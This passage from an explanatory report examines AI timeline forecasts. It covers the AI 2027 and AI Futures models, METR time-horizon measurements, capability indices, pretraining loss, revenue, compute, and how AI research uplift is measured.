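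That deals with the nanosecond example, but it doesn't help anyone choose *r*. At 0.85 the limit is 30 months instead of 45, and at 0.95 it is 90. METR's data were too few and too noisy to determine *r*. titotal drew several curves through the same points, and they led to quite different futures. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed, writing that titotal's section "would have been very at home on our own blog".

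The case for superexponential growth is mostly conceptual. The forecasters conceded that their thinking about it had been underdeveloped in April, but by December they thought they should have given it a probability above 45%. One of their arguments is that a superintelligence would beat people at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Lifland supported this by imagining human coders who run 100 times faster. If they have even a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and can tell when they have succeeded, 100 attempts give them an 87% chance, which is enough to meet an 80% success threshold at any task length where the 2% holds.

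The other argument is that later doublings take different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Lifland expects those latter skills to carry over from one long task to another, which would make the later doublings easier.

I find no date in either argument, and there may not be one to find.

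Growth that stays nearly exponential for years and bends upwards only at the end would also reach infinity. Lifland and Kokotajlo granted that this was conceivable but expected the bend to appear earlier. Lifland's experience of coding suggested that it would begin at tasks that take weeks to months. If so, a curve with a constant 10% reduction speeds up too early. They kept that curve because they found no equally simple one that fitted better.

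titotal also ran the model backwards, and it implied that AI had slowed research down a few years earlier. This turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant the benefit from AI, the multiplier minus 1, to grow at a steady percentage rate, but the code applied the steady rate to the multiplier itself. If AI speeds up research 1.1 times today and 8.5 times at the milestone, the two versions differ halfway there:

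- intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better. The forecasters attributed the better fit largely to luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted a larger correction. The April model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, even though good ideas get harder to find. Accounting for this added 13 months. With all the corrections, Lifland's median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that 30% is still a serious possibility, but correcting the errors roughly doubled the median time to a superhuman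 coder.

The forecasters conceded other points too. They had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores but then set the dates by judgement, and they basically agreed that this part of the model served no purpose. A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* time-horizon trend was a separate sketch, not output from the model, and it had its own bug.

titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that some decisions force a guess. Someone considering law school pays a high cost now for benefits spread over a career, and ignoring AGI amounts to assuming that it is far away. He too favours plans that work across a wide range of dates, so long as the range includes short ones.

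### The AI Futures Model

The model the group published at the end of December 2025 no longer uses RE-Bench or the list of gaps. It follows one AI company through three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and the takeoff after that.

In the coding stage, the time horizon depends on effective compute rather than calendar time. Each doubling of the horizon takes a certain increase in effective compute, and in the median case each increase is 8% smaller than the one before. If chip production or investment slows down, the horizon therefore grows more slowly too. The forecaster guesses the horizon that an Automated Coder (AC) needs, and the model converts it into a level of effective compute and then a date. The main inputs are the size of the company's human workforce and its computing power, which it divides between training, experiments and running AI coders. As AI takes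 over more of the coding, algorithms improve faster, so effective compute grows faster.

The pace of progress from AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company, how good AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a typical one. He raised this to 4 in August 2026.

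The formula for shrinking doublings also applies to takeoff. In the *AI 2027* takeoff model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so all future doublings would fit into 3.3 times the length of the first. At the new model's median ratio of 1.2 for research taste alone, the tenth doubling takes five times as long as the first. The ratio is 0.7 or lower in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. If AC comes late, companies will have huge amounts of computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

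For the superhuman coder, the new model gave December 2031 with Lifland's median inputs. The old one had given January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, so the delay was between three and five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year figure:

| Change | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| Revised estimates, mostly about the time horizon | about 1 year |
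| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

The two years attributed to AI's help come from the mistakes already described and a less optimistic view of how useful AI would be before full automation. AI's progress in 2025 accounts for very little of the five years. The forecasters wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

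The dates were still sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model's date for AC was 2029. Switching to exponential growth moved it to 2034, and also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI models brought it back to 2030. He was also unsure whether AC needed a horizon of one month or 100 years. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's output, while Lifland moved his date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

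### Dating by uplift

In the same post, Kokotajlo wrote that he would prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, if someone measured it every six months. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April 2026 his median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, though they still had no method for extrapolating uplift. In August the AI Futures Project added such a method and gave it more weight than the time horizon.

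The simple version has three inputs. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is the uplift minus 1. If *U* is the uplift now, *A* is the uplift at AC and *D* is the doubling time, then

months until AC = *D* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2x now, 20x at AC and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives other dates:

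| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| AC needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | February 2030 |

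The 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the range from 1.04x to 1.2x comes from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. An error in the present uplift matters less than an error in the doubling time, because halving the benefit delays AC by only one doubling time, while an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally.

The threshold is also much less of a problem than it was with time horizons. The full AI Futures Model puts AC at 32x in the median case, and going from 20x to 32x takes less than four months. In 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. That is almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each.

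The weak point is the assumed growth. Staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for an unusually strong model, but there were only two surveys, seven months apart. That is enough to calculate a doubling time but not to show whether growth is exponential. The group defended exponential growth as a reasonable default for AI trends. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher he respects, had the impression that growth was slower.

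In the full model, the growth isn't exactly exponential. The model uses a curve showing the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability. The forecaster uses the present uplift to place AI on that curve and the growth rate of uplift to set the curve's steepness, then follows it to the level at which AI can do all the coding. Uplift rises faster as AI approaches that level because fewer tasks are left for people.

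### Dating by revenue

Kokotajlo had already given some weight to a very crude method, extrapolating AI companies' revenue. At the end of 2025, the leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters acknowledged that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off.

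The August version links revenue to capability. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. The leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue ∝ 10^(ECI / 15)

With the index at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, this formula implies that revenue grows tenfold every year. Because revenue is linked to the index, its forecast growth can slow if data-centre growth slows, or speed up if AI helps with research. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, so the forecasters assumed current growth of only five- to sevenfold a year.

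They also had to guess how much the leading company would be earning when it achieved AC, and the definition of AC doesn't help with that. At sixfold annual growth, a tenfold error in this guess moves the date by about 15 months.

The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave quite similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. It deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three separate teams would, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share assumptions about future computing power and research. The group admitted it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

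Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that August, trusted the combined result less. His version of the model gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He was also wary of the fastest takeoffs, so he gave a quarter of his simulations a minimum takeoff of six months. Until that update, the model had ignored the time a company needs to retrain its AI after finding a better algorithm, and Halstead suspected that real research has other delays of this kind.

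### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, who ran METR's role-playing exercise, thought this made it hard to understand and too sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Changing the one parameter that controls that shape could move the model's forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa left out time horizons and used eight parameters.

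The central quantity is *f*, the share of AI research and development that AI can do. Its odds rise with effective compute, which is computing power *C* multiplied by software efficiency *S*:

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S* / *E*)^*v*

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* controls how quickly greater capability turns into more automation. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so the same workforce *L* concentrates on a smaller and smaller part of the job. At 90% automation, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. Software then improves at the rate

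d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and the higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

The equation for *f* is enough for a rough estimate. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. Starting from the middle of that range, the odds have to rise 165-fold for that share to reach 99%. With *v* also in the middle of its range, this requires effective compute to grow about 2 million-fold. Kwa assumed that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches the required level in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Across the full range of *v*, the date varies from the start of 2029 to 2034.

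In the full model, both kinds of growth can change. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032, though the write-up gives both the middle and the end of that year. The date depends mostly on *v* and β. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is 2034.

Kwa made the date later by assuming that the time horizon doesn't grow superexponentially, that AI never automates quite all the work, and that progress on automated tasks can't make up for slow progress on the rest. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the automated share of coding approaches 105%, so it eventually passes 100%. Kwa considered the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. Kwa's assumption about how labour and computing power combine makes the date earlier. It implies that unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed workforce, which Lifland found implausible. Kwa answered that the balance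 between labour and computing power changes too little over the period to affect the result much.

This is good evidence that dates in the early 2030s don't depend on a time horizon that goes to infinity, or on AI with superhuman research taste. Kwa went further and suspected that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. That is a lot to conclude from about 15 hours of work. The parameter ranges were educated guesses, partly from other timelines models, so the model's agreement with the AI Futures Model isn't independent confirmation. The equation for *f* also guarantees 99% automation once effective compute has grown enough, which is one of the things a sceptic would dispute.

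Kwa also could not test the model on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Kwa thought the two largest uncertainties were how fast algorithms are improving and how much real work a given gain in effective compute lets AI take over.

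## The capability and business figures that forecasters watch

Nobody can observe either of those things directly, so forecasters watch figures that should change with them. They look at how long a task AI can complete, how it scores across many benchmarks, how well a newly trained model predicts text, and how much revenue and computing power AI companies have. In 2026 these figures often conflicted.

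### Time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR first needs to know how long tasks take people. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) timed skilled people on software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The longer a task took people, the less often the models completed it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributed this more to AI agents' difficulty stringing many actions together than to a lack of skill at any one step.

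For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls with length, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

At *t* = *h* this is one half. For 80% success, (*t*/*h*)^*k* has to be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and much shorter if *k* is small. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a *k* of about 0.8. The last two rows below extend the same curve to reliabilities that METR doesn't report.

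| Success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can leave the AI alone for two hours. The 50% horizon is a reasonable guide when someone can easily check the result and try again, but horizons at higher success rates matter more when failures are serious or hard to notice.

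In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the 50% horizon estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, but the revised estimates show a faster recent trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
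| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of 3.6-fold a year, and 89 days means 17-fold. METR attributed the faster trend mostly to the change of tasks. On the new tasks, the estimated horizon for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The growth between these two models was therefore 26-fold on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones.

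*METR Time Horizons*, an essay responding to version 1.1, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast trend to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. It argued that companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so fast once it used a large share of their computing power.

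The slowdown had not come by November 2026. METR published its next update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week (about 40 hours), and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Ajeya Cotra, who made the brain-based forecast of 2020 and now works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40.

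### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it fails half the time, and by early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, a gap that AI would take 13 months to cross at one doubling every 3.6 months. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

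METR also has little data on how long people take to do long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that should take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. For shorter tasks, it averages the times of the people who succeeded, which leaves out everyone who gave up or got the wrong answer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis and found that including the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

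The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the slope doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR recruited better people for its harder tasks, it would underestimate how long tasks take by more for the long ones than for the short ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

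Another problem is that each doubling of task length may not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth since GPT-4 probably came from moving through this easier range. But that can't explain the growth since early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later.

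A narrower worry is that AI companies train on the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the range of task lengths that mattered most for models at the time contained only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering. OpenAI had openly targeted both. Getting one or two more of the 14 right would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, even if the model had improved at nothing else.

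### The same AI on other kinds of work

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the spring of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI's 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on certain software tasks than on METR's tasks. These software tasks are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had previously expected a factor of about four, and now thought that well over 100 was plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work of an AI company, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's.

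| Kind of task | 50% horizon if METR's figure is 12 hours |
| --- | --- |
| Easily checked software, few new ideas | 240 hours, or six working weeks |
| METR's tasks | 12 hours |
| Random tasks inside an AI company | 4 to 6 hours |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40 to 60. At the current rate of growth, AI would need more than a year and a half to make up that difference.

Greenblatt's explanation is that AI can write its own tests for an easily checked task and then keep working until its program passes them. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it tries again. He gave AIs two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work, though the code was poor. On a research task to improve something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over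 a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

These were one researcher's judgements about a handful of projects, so the factor of 20 is very uncertain. He also thought the horizon at 90% reliability was far shorter even on easily checked tasks. METR's own data also support the direction of the effect, which is much more believable than its size. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

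Passing a test doesn't always mean the work is usable. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI fixes real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the fixes. According to METR's *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. At that rate, a model that scores 80% produces an acceptable fix about 40% of the time. METR didn't conclude that the AIs were incapable of doing better, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get a reviewer's comments and try again.

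*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argued that the gap between METR's tasks and real work is much larger than Greenblatt's factor of two or three. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' general benchmark scores, then compared them with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the strongest model available in September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures come to about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

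This is a serious challenge to anyone who reads METR's chart as a record of what AI can do at work. But the 80% line exaggerates the difference if some real tasks are impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. METR removes tasks that turn out to be confusing or broken, whereas an office doesn't. Suppose 15% of the tasks employees give an AI were impossible. The AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on GPT-5's curve that by itself makes the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no imperfect AI would have an 80% horizon.

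Greenblatt was also comparing 50% horizons, where impossible tasks matter less, so both could be roughly right. Internal company data is more useful than METR's tasks for forecasting when AI will replace programmers, but companies have published very little of it.

### Capability indices

A benchmark that was hard for the models of 2023 is no use for comparing the models of 2026 if they all score nearly 100%. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking overlapping benchmarks. The oldest and newest models may have no useful test in common, but each shares tests with the models in between.

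The statistics come from school examinations, where they let examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets them out for a mathematics index that it built to resemble ECI. The chance that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together. ECI works in much the same way, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 161 in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast is a score on this scale.

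Epoch AI used four measures to test whether progress had sped up: ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

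WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies hadn't focused on training for those conditions. Progress elsewhere may have come partly from training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI may also have missed an acceleration, since it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

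Several other curves, including some that keep getting steeper, fit the data nearly as well as the two straight lines. Epoch AI therefore couldn't determine a precise growth rate, and its results don't settle the argument over superexponential growth.

There is a deeper difficulty with asking whether an index is accelerating, which is that its points have no natural size. In the formula above, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, raising ability from 0 to 1 to 2 raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73% to 88%. Nothing in the scores requires those two steps to be equal amounts of ability. If *x* = e^θ and *y* = e^*b*, the same formula becomes

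P(correct) = *x*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

This leaves the predicted result for every model on every question unchanged. But if θ rises in a straight line across a series of models, *x* grows exponentially, so someone could report either steady progress or an explosion depending on which of the two they plot.

This objection is strong against claims of gradual acceleration, because a different scale can straighten a gentle curve. It is weaker against a sudden break, because a slope that doubles at one moment also doubles at that moment on any other smooth scale. A break could still come from the benchmarks, for example if the newer ones happened to suit reasoning models best. Both measures accelerated in 2024, but this is only partly independent confirmation, because the time horizon relies heavily on programming tasks too.

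An index for the whole industry can also hide differences between companies. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist then separated the ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no acceleration that year but a similar one, also about twofold, in late 2025.

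Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If so, each company sped up once, at different times, and the recent acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is helping with research than it first appears. This explanation fits the public scores, but those are sparse, and METR also had internal evidence that Anthropic didn't allow it to publish.

### Pretraining loss

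A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The loss measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. If the text consists of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token after reading the ones before it, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

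Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss can keep falling after models have reached the maximum score on a benchmark.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that companies should use such figures for shared safety limits. He thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. At the new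 rate, the loss falls as much in seven months as it did in the previous four years.

The multiple depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gave METR's range as four to ten times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reported that OpenAI admitted its code sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement.

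OpenAI also changed the way it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. If the new method divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the trend before 2026 could look flatter than it was, which would exaggerate the change in 2026.

Even a perfectly measured loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, and found that their losses were about the same but their capability scores were 127 and 149. By Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecaster relying on loss would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress in that time, although its models improved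 enormously.

In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up to match. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss doesn't change, and slower gains could hide the benefit of better pretraining. METR presented this as a hypothesis.

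One fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden fall is that OpenAI was clearing a backlog of research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model the company finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. If this explanation is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

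Anthropic's record gives this some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December. METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce that difference but would not explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all, so some real acceleration is likely, though probably well below sevenfold.

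As with the other measures, no one knows what level of loss an Automated Coder would need. Mowshowitz quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

### Revenue and valuation

Companies don't usually keep paying for software that fails. Revenue therefore captures some of what benchmarks leave out, including reliability, ease of use and whether anyone needs the task done. It is also measured in money and has no upper limit.

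Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. If each rate continued for a year, the first would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by 4.7. The AI Futures Project had assumed in August that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, so the third-quarter rate was slightly below its range and the second-quarter rate was far above it.

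AI's abilities can't have changed direction that sharply in three months. Revenue also depends on how many chips a company can rent and whether it is taking customers from rivals. Anthropic's growth would overstate the industry's progress to the extent that the company took business from OpenAI. In the same quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that sells below cost can raise its revenue without its AI becoming more useful.

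Revenue can understate progress too. Customers need time to reorganise their work around a new model, and a company that keeps its best model for its own research earns nothing from it directly. The second problem would be worst in the situation short-timeline forecasters describe, where automated research is worth more to the company than sales.

Valuation is less useful because it is a forecast. Investors pay for the profits they expect over many years, so a high price reflects their belief in AI's future, which may come from reading the same scenarios as everyone else. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Within a week the shares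 had fallen below the offer price, and by 4 December, Fortune reported, they were about 45% above it. The company's implied value rose by more than $600 billion in a little over a week.

### Computing power

Computing power is an input that limits what AI companies can try. Forecasters can estimate it from chip sales and data centres' electricity supply, without help from the companies. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The more recent rate is close to the 2.6-fold growth Kwa assumed in his eight-parameter model. The largest data centre in operation in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts available for its computers, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

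Counting chips doesn't show how well they suit a particular job. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much work the world's chips could do if they all ran AI agents. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at running agents, and Epoch AI expected growth to slow. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold over roughly the same period, so the company must have obtained a larger share of the chips, kept them busier or earned more from each unit of computing.

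Chip sales also don't show how companies divide the chips between research, training and customers, so two companies with the same number of chips could make very different progress. *METR Time Horizons* noted that horizons had been growing much faster than computing power, which grew three- to fourfold a year, and took this as a sign that better methods matter more than many forecasters had thought. It also warned that companies could not keep expanding at the current rate for long after 2030, because doing so would cost trillions of dollars.

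A footnote to the same essay called it "a bit suspicious" that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, though the essay leaned towards coincidence. The three do affect each other, since revenue pays for chips, chips are used to train better models, and better models bring in revenue. In late 2026 the time horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, but Anthropic's latest quarter implied that its revenue was growing less than fivefold a year. If revenue keeps growing at that slower rate, companies will find it harder to pay for the chips that the faster forecasts assume.

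## Measuring whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The fast scenarios need AI that helps to build better AI. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence would arrive years later without the growing research boost that OpenBrain gets from its own AI. Rapid growth in computing power, revenue and benchmark scores would not show that this is happening, because all three could grow quickly while people still did the research.

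This is also the hardest signal to observe. Measuring it means comparing a company's progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe. Companies also use their best models internally before the public sees them. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that even for public models, the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### From faster coding to faster progress

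A company that reports a fourfold gain in productivity could mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in spring 2026, distinguishes between them. The company might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that losing AI would be as bad as losing three-quarters of its staff. The strongest meaning is that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration. "Researcher uplift" has this meaning here because it is the most useful one for forecasting.

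Coding uplift is usually larger than researcher uplift because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding four times as fast, the same work takes 62.5% of a week, an uplift of 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, the other half of the work would limit the uplift to 2x.

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't give them more chips to test them on. Greenblatt's rough formula for this is

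speed of algorithmic progress = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is researcher uplift and *C* is the computing power available for experiments, relative to what the company would otherwise have had. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, so

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 + ⅓

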